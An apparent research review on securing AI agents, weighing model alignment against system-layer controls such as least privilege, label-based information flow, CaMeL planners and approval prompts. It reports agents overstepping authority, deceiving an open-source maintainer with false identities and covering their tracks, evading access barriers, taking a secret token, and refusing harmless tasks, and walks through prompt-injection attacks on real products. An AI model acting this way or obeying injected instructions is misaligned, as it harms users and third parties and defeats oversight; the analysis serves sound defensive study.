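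In the first part, models failed 3.3 to 16.7% of the time when the request made the necessary authority fairly plain, but 75.3 to 87.3% of the time when its wording hinted at a wider scope than the job needed. The prompt asked for a skill that could do the job but didn't ask for the narrowest one, so this part measures what models do when they aren't told to limit their authority.

The guides stated what each skill allowed and what its limits were, yet failure rates reached 71.1 to 96.0% for requests close to those limits. Li and colleagues conclude that the models treated written limits as "advisory text".

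### Limits written into the prompt

A command such as "delete user 7731" by definition doesn't state who authorised it, but *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* infers too quickly that the model's input must lack this information too. A system prompt can list the mailboxes an employee may read, and the employee can tell the assistant to look only in her own. Experiments are needed to show whether a model obeys these limits, and *FORTIS* shows only that the models of early 2026 often didn't.

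OpenAI ran a test that separates the effect of the written rule from the effect of training. It placed agents in simulated workplace software for email, messaging, sales and project management. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely. The agents ran once without special instructions and once with a confirmation policy, which specifies when to stop and get the user's approval.

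| Share of tasks with a harmful or unauthorised outcome | No policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The written policy more than halved the rate for the three older models. Sol's rate on unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. These models could clearly use a statement of their authority when given one. Astra behaved better without the policy than the others did with it, and adding the policy made little difference. Its training seems to have taught it much of the caution that the older models showed only when given a written policy.

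### Can training supply restraint?

OpenAI's best-known evidence for trained restraint comes from a honeypot, a tempting target planted to see whether an agent will attack it. The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a specified system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI put a second copy of the flag outside the assigned target, in the test software, where a simpler attack would reach it. An agent that kept failing at its task could cheat by attacking the test software instead.

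OpenAI announced that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The system card gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. Astra solved its assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases, but it never attacked the honeypot. Both models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers' versions have.

This result is evidence against the claim that training can't teach a model restraint, particularly since the limit was partly implicit. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model would recognise the planted system as off limits without an explicit prohibition. The company says it didn't build honeypot training environments to target this test, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks.

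The test covers only two planted services in one type of exercise. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the task was impossible on purpose, so some of its good behaviour may have come from suspecting a test. OpenAI cautions that zero observed attacks can't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real work.

Two of OpenAI's other tests, both built after Astra's training ended, gave mixed results. In one, a second model had just blocked an action and told the agent not to attempt anything similar. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the agent met a barrier in its environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way through in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, but Astra's results suggest that it treats an explicit refusal as binding more reliably than an error message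 with the same meaning.

### Ten runs on the live internet

By the time OpenAI published these results, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen agents exceed their authority outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

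In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed on July 28, 2026, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI stopped the runs within an hour and has found no resulting harm.

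AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had arranged for the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to be off. The network rules worked as configured and the agents didn't escape from their sandbox, but the rules allowed more than AISI meant to authorise. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, rather than a containment failure like the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which models broke through isolation controls.

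OpenAI says in its account of the runs that the prompt named the networks the agents were to attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI intended the simulated networks to be the only permitted targets, but nobody had told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders or to avoid deceiving people. AISI explains that such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

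About 21% of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the 35 Sol runs included an unsanctioned action, but this comparison is rough. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without leaving the intended scope, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

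AISI warns that it cannot yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Even so, the incident is strong evidence that alignment training didn't reliably supply a limit that the people running the exercise had taken for granted.

### One change to the scope

AISI then simulated this situation and tested Astra in it. The agent faced a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models imitated the responses of every tool and website, so no real project was at risk.

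OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in scope. It wrote malicious contributions, invented identities and sometimes made legitimate contributions first to build trust. When AISI reworded the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs.

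That thirtyfold fall is the best available evidence on whether a model can respect a limit it is told. The model and the exercise stayed the same, and the main difference was clearer instructions about what the model was authorised to do. The same model never attacked the wrong system in OpenAI's honeypot test, so the 12% rate shows that its restraint there did not fully carry over to a different kind of temptation.

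The simulation may have affected the numbers. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and sometimes noticed real inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 12% would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in real projects. AISI is still investigating this. It also notes that other developers' models have wrongly declared parts of an environment simulated before taking unauthorised actions in it.

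### What a model cannot check

The second claim in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* is too strong. Training and clear instructions can both produce restraint, and Astra shows much more restraint than Sol. Li and Zhao could reply that Astra has learned only a surface sign of authority, such as a general wariness of infrastructure outside the task, and the uneven results are consistent with that. But a habit that cuts violations from 18.8% of tasks to 3.4% is useful whatever its origin, and it does not support removing defences from the model.

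The weaker claim holds up. A model can't work out a limit that depends on facts nobody gave it. Common sense fills some gaps. For example, Astra left outside projects alone in 439 of the 499 runs, even though it had no rule about the internet. But a model can't tell from common sense whether this company lets its purchasing staff read the director's mail.

OpenAI found similar gaps when it replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in only 34 of them, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of the 34, an employee had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. The request covered debugging, but nobody in the conversation had given Astra permission to take the token. Another employee might have considered taking it a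 normal part of debugging, and Astra could only have found out whether it was allowed by asking.

Asking for permission helps only if the model can tell who is answering. In AISI's simulation, Astra often (81%) tried to get the user's permission before certain actions, but it sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning had identified the messages as automated. Better training might correct this failure of restraint. A forged approval is a harder problem. If an outside email tells the purchasing assistant that the finance director has approved sending bank details to a new auditor, the model can judge whether this sounds plausible, but it cannot establish on its own that the director wrote it.

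The harness could give the model a tool that looks up permissions or confirms an approval with the person concerned. This information would be reliable only because the system layer had checked it, and the model could still ignore it. Even with an explicit limit, there were two violations in 500 runs of AISI's test, and a login service that accepted wrong passwords at that rate would be considered broken.

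Moving the decision out of the model doesn't settle what *A* should contain. Li and Zhao list as an open problem how much authority to declare in advance for an open-ended task and how much to infer from the request. The purchasing employee asked why a delivery was late. She didn't list the mailboxes, folders and recipients the job would involve, and she probably couldn't have before the assistant started looking.

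## What can controls outside the model guarantee, and at what cost?

Software can keep the purchasing assistant out of the director's mailbox only if somebody writes that limit in a form the software can apply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first released in May 2026 and revised since, argues that improving the model doesn't remove the need for this work. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing every security rule outside the model.

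"Untrusted" here means that the product must stay secure with any model a company might plug in, whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a mistake or a misaligned goal. It doesn't imply that the model is malicious. The paper objects to relying on the model partly because ordinary language depends on context, which makes a model's reading of an instruction a weak basis for authorisation. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs.

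Explicit rules improve more predictably than training does. If a company narrows the set of permitted actions without changing the enforcement software, everything it banned before stays banned. Training does not guarantee that earlier prohibitions will hold, as Li and Zhao's experiment showed with a deletion command.

### Five principles and a conditional guarantee

The position rests on five principles from older work on computer security, which the paper also uses to explain eleven real attacks on AI products. Here is what each would require of the email assistant:

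| Principle | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component gets only the permissions its task requires | The assistant holds a token for every mailbox |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers can't alter the trusted computing base | A stranger's email can add an address to the list of approved recipients |
| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request | The monitor checks emails but not calendar invitations, which also carry text to outsiders |
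| Secure information flow | Data never reaches places the policy forbids, even indirectly | Bank details leave inside a permitted reply to the supplier |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and programmers | The employee approves a message without reading it |

Controls outside the model can guarantee that an action the policy forbids won't happen, whatever the model writes. This guarantee holds if the monitor checks every action before it takes effect and the trusted computing base works correctly.

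In the earlier arithmetic, *p* was the chance that the model gives way, and *q* was the chance that the system layer lets a bad call through. When all three conditions hold, *q* is 0 for a forbidden action, so the action is blocked whatever the value of *p*. If any condition fails, *q* can rise to 1. For example, a monitor that doesn't check calendar invitations will pass every theft that uses one, whereas a classifier misses some fraction of bad actions.

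Permitted actions fall outside the guarantee. The assistant can still send the warehouse manager the wrong delivery date.

### An instruction the model obeys

Suppose the supplier's email contains the planted paragraph about bank details, and the model obeys it immediately.

One defence is to give the model only the permissions its task needs. When the employee asks about the late delivery, the harness obtains a token that only permits reading her mailbox and the contract folder and sending mail to colleagues. The token lets the model search her mailbox for "bank details", and the search returns four messages. The model then writes a call to send them to the attacker, but the mail server rejects the call because the token doesn't cover outside recipients.

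This works only when the task requires no external messages. If the employee had asked the assistant to answer the supplier, the token would have to allow external messages, and the model could put the bank details in one. It would have permission both to read the details and to send the message, and only the combination is harmful.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, therefore has the reference monitor keep a record of each session. The monitor sorts every tool call into a type, such as reading confidential data or sending something outside, and records the types already used. It then blocks any call that would complete a forbidden combination. Once the assistant has opened the messages about bank details, for example, it can't send an external email. The record is stored outside the model, so nothing the model writes can erase it.

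Most tests can't show how well such a monitor works, because a model that resists attacks rarely makes a harmful tool call for it to block. Muruaga's test software instead inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had obeyed. The test covered 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack from AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark from the last section. Data theft succeeded 75 to 100% of the time without the monitor, depending on the type of work, and never with it. The monitor cut the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroyed data and from 90.5% to 12.1% for those that manipulated records.

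Eighteen attacks still got through. In fourteen, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event, so the monitor couldn't distinguish the two actions. In the other four, the policy had no rule against reading and then deleting. In a separate test on the InjecAgent benchmark, the monitor blocked all 544 attempted data thefts, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair from the policy.

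Muruaga configured the rules separately for each kind of work in the benchmarks. The zeros therefore show what a suitable policy can achieve, but not how often a company would write one. With the monitor in place, agents also completed the user's task 13.9 percentage points less often when the system refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points less often when a simulated person approved those actions.

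### Following the data with labels

A rule against combining access to confidential data with outside communication also blocks harmless messages. Once the assistant has read anything confidential, it can't send a supplier even a thank-you note. Information flow control is more precise because it tracks which data could have influenced each message.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a version with two labels on every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. If the model produces *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine as

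ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The symbol ⊔ means "take the stricter of the two". The result is untrusted if either input was, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read it. Suppose the employee and the warehouse manager may read the supplier's email, and the employee and the finance director may read the messages about bank details. Anything the model writes after reading both is untrusted, and only the employee may read it.

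The monitor lets a message go out if it passes either of two tests. A message passes the trusted-action test if the model decided to send it before untrusted data entered the model's context. It passes the permitted-flow test if every recipient may read the data it contains. The forwarding call fails both, because the model wrote it after reading a stranger's email and the attacker isn't on any list of permitted readers.

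The legitimate note to the warehouse manager goes through the same tests. It fails the trusted-action test because the model had to read the supplier's email to learn the new date. It passes the permitted-flow test if the model has read only material that the manager may see. But if the model has also obeyed the planted paragraph and opened the messages about bank details, the manager is no longer on the combined list. The monitor then blocks the note as well, so the attacker can still stop the work despite being unable to steal the data.

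### Separating the planner from the reader

That problem arises because one model both reads the mail and chooses the actions. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, which combines this split with labels.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A planning model reads the user's request but never sees untrusted content. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the delivery request, a simplified version might be:

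```
emails = search_mail(sender="supplier")
date = extract("new delivery date", emails)
send_mail(to="warehouse manager", text=date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the emails in a variable. The `extract` line calls a second model, which reads the emails but has no tools and can only return a value. This quarantined model reads the planted paragraph and may well obey it, but the program has no line that forwards anything to the attacker. According to the formal analysis of such designs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection can't add a call to a fixed plan and can only make an answer wrong.

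However, a wrong answer alone can leak data. In one of the paper's examples, the injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. To guard against this, CaMeL records each value's sources and permitted readers, and its interpreter checks a policy before every tool call.

Data can also leak without appearing in any message. If a program sends the supplier "yes" when a confidential budget exceeds some figure and "no" otherwise, the supplier learns something about the budget from either answer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels miss this kind of leak if they track data but not which branch of the program ran. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to catch it, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL's label tracking can overlook a branch the program did not take, so a value can keep a trusted label even though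 untrusted data determined it. A proof about the design therefore applies to a real product only if the product's interpreter behaves as the proof assumes.

### What isolation costs in finished work

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how CaMeL affects task completion and attack success with newer models. They adapted AgentDojo's 97 tasks for a coordinating agent that delegates to specialists. The adapted tasks were about as hard for undefended models as the originals. The table compares undefended agents with agents that each run CaMeL separately. It reports task completion in runs without attacks and attack success across 949 attacks per model and set-up.

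| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The three older models lost roughly half their completed tasks, while GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 13.4 percentage points. Fable 5's scores are low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, which it possibly did because they resembled a security test. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%, a difference of three tasks. Stronger models seem better at writing a program that accounts for what they will find.

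The best argument against accepting CaMeL's 13.4-point loss comes from GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding it brought no measurable security. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that result as general robustness, and the model's much worse results on Gray Swan's attacks support them. Better wording can raise an attack's success rate against the model, but it can't add a line to CaMeL's plan, because the planner writes the plan without seeing the attack.

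The benchmark may also understate how much these controls limit an agent. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or policy partway through. Real work often requires such changes. If the supplier's email mentions that a second warehouse now handles the order, an ordinary agent can look up the new manager, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner allowed for that possibility in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failed tasks to committing to a plan this early.

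Other measurements are less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own design, which lets the model choose its actions step by step, completed 59 and let a few attacks through. CaMeL's completion rate was 29.9% in this test and 73.2% with GPT-5.5, so no single figure can describe how much it reduces task completion. The result depends on the model and also on preparation. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output, because the planner must write code to handle results it hasn't seen.

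### Successors to CaMeL

Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard is harder to plan in advance, because an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a response to every screen it could foresee. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, and the agent used only about half of it. The design kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

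An attacker could still choose among the prepared branches, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many plans include a step that closes a website's cookie notice, so a fake notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to a malicious site. Policies are little help because a click at a given position on the screen might close a notice, buy something or delete a file.

Several CaMeL agents working together can also be less secure than one alone, even when each follows its own rules. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction, and a third agent sent messages. The coordinator copied the planted instruction into its request to the messaging agent without acting on it. The messaging agent's planner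 treated the whole request as a trusted user's words and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. No attack succeeded against it. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%, while Fable 5's barely changed.

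CaMeL checks its rules at each call, so it may detect a violation only after most of the work is done. CaMeLoT by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before anything runs. For example, a company could require that no message is sent before the employee has approved a draft, and the checker would search every path through the program for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns the path to the planner to guide repairs. Because the number of times a loop will run isn't known in advance, the checker allows for every possibility and sometimes rejects a safe plan.

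### Where the policy comes from

All these systems need a correct policy, and writing one is harder than enforcing it. An Android app has a fixed set of functions, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent gets its task as a sentence. A colleague would understand "Don't share anything sensitive with the supplier", but software needs a definition of "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the ideal as a formal policy that agrees with the original sentence in every situation the product could reach. Nobody can check that agreement directly, because the sentence is ambiguous.

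A language model could do the translation, but its mistakes would become part of the trusted computing base. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite AgentSpec, a system whose automatically written rules had a recall of 70.96%, which they interpret as missing nearly 30% of the necessary constraints. Muruaga's result from removing a single rule suggests how serious such gaps could be.

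The policy may also have to change during the task. For example, an agent fixing a bug can't know in advance which files it will have to open. But if what the agent reads can widen its permissions, an attacker can plant text to widen them. Xiang and colleagues would let a model judge some of these changes, but would show it only a structured summary of the proposed change, not raw web pages or emails. That should make the model much harder to manipulate, but it only lowers the probability of error. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds models unsatisfactory as reference monitors because they can't provide a guarantee.

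Labels also cause difficulty, because a language model mixes everything it reads and nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs shaped a given sentence. The safe assumption is that all of them did. After a morning's work, the email assistant's output could carry the restrictions of every message it had opened, and it might not be allowed to write to anyone. Security researchers call this label explosion. They could remove one input at a time and check whether the output changes, but this only estimates each input's influence, which isn't enough for a guarantee like CaMeL's. The usual solution is an authorised exception, which exempts a particular piece of data from its label's restrictions.

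Complete mediation is difficult because an agent's tools work at different levels of the computer. Suppose the company blocks outside addresses in the email tool but also gives the assistant a command line for handling spreadsheets. The assistant can then upload a file to a website with one command, which the email tool's rules don't cover. At the level of the operating system, the upload appears as a network connection, with nothing to show whether the file is a price list or the payroll. The company has to either block the connection altogether or add a check that can classify the file's contents, and do the same for every other tool.

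Meta's "Rule of Two" (2025) makes much of this analysis unnecessary. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it handles untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three. The company could stop it from reading outsiders' mail, stop it from sending messages by itself, or require a person to approve its actions.

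### What companies deploy

Most companies choose to rely on a person. Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026, and sorted the defences that involve users' intentions into five categories.

| Defence | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope settings, such as permitted folders | 4 | 16 |
| Approval of individual actions | 5 | 15 |
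| Written policies | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data | 8 | 0 |
| Checking actions against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

Written policies have the most papers in Wang and colleagues' table and are in 14 products, which contradicts their description of the two undeployed categories as the ones academics study most. Labels, the basis of the strongest guarantees above, had eight papers and no deployment. The survey relied on public documents, so it would miss a company that tracks labels internally without mentioning it.

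The count of 14 products with written policies overstates the protection they offer, because many of those policies are instructions in ordinary language, such as the CLAUDE.md file in which a developer tells Claude Code what to avoid. Like a system prompt, such a file works only if the model complies.

Wang and colleagues take the popularity of approvals and scope settings as evidence that human judgement works better in practice than automated alternatives. Another explanation is that an approval button is easy to add to an existing product, whereas labels require a company to classify its data and rebuild the agent around them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

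### Approval fatigue

An approval prompt enforces a rule in that the action waits until somebody clicks, but whether the click protects anything depends on that person's attention. Wang and colleagues describe a developer who asks Claude Code to reorganise the login code and then faces dozens of prompts for file changes, commands and network requests. People in this position start approving without reading, which is known as approval fatigue, or they choose "always allow", which permanently widens the agent's permissions. Only two of the 21 products had a way to narrow them again.

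Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. To measure how much protection the prompts provide, a tester would have to mix harmful requests into ordinary work and count how many of them users blocked. But at a 93% approval rate, most prompts don't change the outcome, which gives users a reason to stop reading them. Some products now let a model approve routine actions instead.

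Information flow control can also reduce how often an agent asks for approval, and Kolluri and colleagues think this changes how its drawbacks should be measured. Earlier studies compared a defended agent that couldn't ask anyone for help with an undefended agent that could act without restriction. Real products usually require approval for consequential actions, so they counted how many approvals each design needed. With OpenAI's older o3-mini model on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that asked about every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding labels and asking only when an action broke a policy cut this to 32, and FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planner, cut it to 19. The completion rates were about the same.

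The share of tasks that agents finished without any approval was 24.3% for the ordinary agent, 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, the researchers' own design, which gives the planner the policies so that it can plan around them. Labels therefore save work for a company that would otherwise insist on approvals, but a company content to let its agent act alone gets fewer finished tasks with no such saving.

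No attacks succeeded in these AgentDojo tests, on the assumption that a person reviews every request and stops the malicious ones. This assumption is more plausible when there are fewer prompts, but each prompt then matters more. Prudentia lets a user endorse a whole document as trusted, so one endorsement can replace ten approvals for an email that lists ten jobs. If the email also contains a hidden paragraph about bank details, the system will trust that paragraph too. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the prompt show the data's labels and origin, but leave the design of such a screen to future work.

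## Which layer failed in breaches of deployed AI products?

Labels, narrow tokens and approval screens all have drawbacks for a company, so it helps to know where real products have failed. Some published breaches involved no decision by a model. In others, an attacker deceived the model and the system layer allowed the resulting action. In a smaller group, there was no attacker, and the model did the damage while working for its own user.

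For each case, one can ask whether a perfectly aligned model would have prevented the harm. Such a model could still mistake a forged request for a genuine one, because it has only its input to go on, and it can't protect a database that strangers can reach without going through the model.

### Breaches without a decision by the model

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems and report flaws. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's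 advanced models.

Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of these systems, but says it never reached customers' conversations, Claude's replies, source code or model weights. Anthropic also says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a vendor's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both accounts could be true if Cathedral's 12-hour figure excludes the earlier attempts. Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day.

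The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Outsiders can't settle this while the report is a draft and the vendors are unnamed. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Washington Post*'s coverage, includes the opinion of Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the draft for the *Post*. Stamos thought the researchers had found a major problem that affects every company that connects outside applications to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

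Claude made no decision along this route, so even perfect alignment would not have closed it. The weakness was in the vendors' software and in the access Anthropic's systems gave that software. Anthropic responded only at the system layer, by disabling the affected tools until their vendors confirmed a repair.

Intruders reportedly reached one of Anthropic's models through a vendor as well. Salesforce Ben's *Claude Mythos Security Breach* relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that it would release the model to a limited number of companies for testing. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access went any further. The intruders wanted the model itself. Better alignment might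 have limited what they could do with it, but the login system is responsible for checking who may use a model before the model receives any text.

In Google's case, the failure was in permissions within a single platform. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reported in July that researchers had created a rogue agent on Google's AI platform with a single edit permission. That agent could then take over every other agent in the same project. At a company with this setup, someone allowed to edit the holiday-booking assistant could gain control of the purchasing assistant, which reads the mail. The platform lacked a boundary to prevent permission to change one agent from giving power over the rest. Alignment offers little protection here, because a person who controls an agent's configuration can change what the model is told to do.

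### Lilli and the exposed chat databases

The fullest public account of a breach in this group is CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. It describes an attack on Lilli, an internal AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. On February 28, 2026, CodeWall, a security company, pointed an autonomous agent at Lilli without giving the agent a password. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the entire production database.

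Lilli had more than 200 endpoints (addresses where other programs can send it requests), and 22 of them required no login. One of these had a SQL injection flaw, an old database weakness that programmers know how to prevent. McKinsey's programmers had protected part of the input but missed another part. The database held 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The agent could also read individual employees' search histories by combining the SQL injection flaw with a second one.

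McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the day after CodeWall wrote to it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability but said it had found no evidence that client data or confidential client information were accessed. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from an alarming story. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* cites a critic who thinks CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had demonstrated, blurring the difference between having access to data and taking it. The figure of 46.5 million is therefore the number of messages an intruder could have read, whether or not anyone took them.

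Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with one command. Nobody did, but if somebody had, even a perfectly aligned model would have been poor protection, because the system prompt takes priority over the user's requests. The model might refuse an obviously harmful instruction, but a new rule for valuing companies would look like ordinary company policy. Consultants would then get bad advice from a model following instructions that appeared to come from its developer. CodeWall claims such a change would leave no trace in the logs, though this depends on whether a company records changes to its database.

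The other well-documented case needed even less skill. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes three Sears Home Services databases that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found open to anyone, without passwords or encryption. They held 3.7 million transcripts from customer chatbots and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's voice agents, along with names, home addresses and repair details. Some recordings ran for hours and picked up household noise after the call had ended. A password would have stopped a casual visitor, and recording for less time would have left less to expose. The data would have been just as exposed if the chatbots had followed their instructions perfectly in every conversation.

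Wharton blames both exposures on rushed or misconfigured deployments. Misconfiguration fits, but haste probably doesn't explain Lilli's exposure, because Lilli had been in production for over two years. CodeWall says that McKinsey's scanners had found no problems. If so, McKinsey tested the system layer, but its tools missed this variant of the flaw.

Claude Code had a settings-file flaw that let a stranger's command run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. As in these other cases, a better model would not have fixed the vulnerability.

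### Eleven attacks that deceived the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real products and lists the security principles that each one violated. All eleven used planted instructions or similar deception, so the model's behaviour contributed to every one.

| Product or attack | What the model was led to do | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Find private data and hide it in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
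| ChatGPT memory | Store an instruction that sent later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance, information flow (least privilege) |
| Claude Code | Read secret keys and send them out | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | Open its files to the internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Send secrets to an outside server | Least privilege, information flow |
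| Amp | Change its own security settings | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Cursor | Leak secrets from a developer's computer | Least privilege, information flow (complete mediation, tamper resistance) |
| DeepSeek | Produce code that ran in the victim's browser | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools | Produce hidden codes that the terminal carried out | Complete mediation, information flow |
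| ChatGPT Operator | Copy personal details to the attacker's web page | Information flow, human weak link |
| Computer-use agents | Copy a command from a web page and run it | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

The principles in brackets appear in the paper's case descriptions but not in its summary table. For Operator, the human weak link appears only in the table. According to the table, all eleven attacks violated secure information flow, six violated least privilege, three violated complete mediation, two violated tamper resistance and two involved the human weak link. The count for information flow is high partly because the paper defines the principle broadly. In the first Devin case, for example, the paper counts the agent's acceptance of instructions from an unknown source as a violation in itself.

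The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot closely resembles the earlier email assistant example. An attacker sent a message with hidden instructions, and the user asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot instead searched for sensitive information and encoded it invisibly in a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. A model that recognised the planted instructions would have written only the summary. The system also failed to limit how much private data Copilot could search in response to a stranger's message, and it did not check the link. A session rule like Muruaga's might also have stopped the theft, but only if its monitor counted writing a link as sending data outside.

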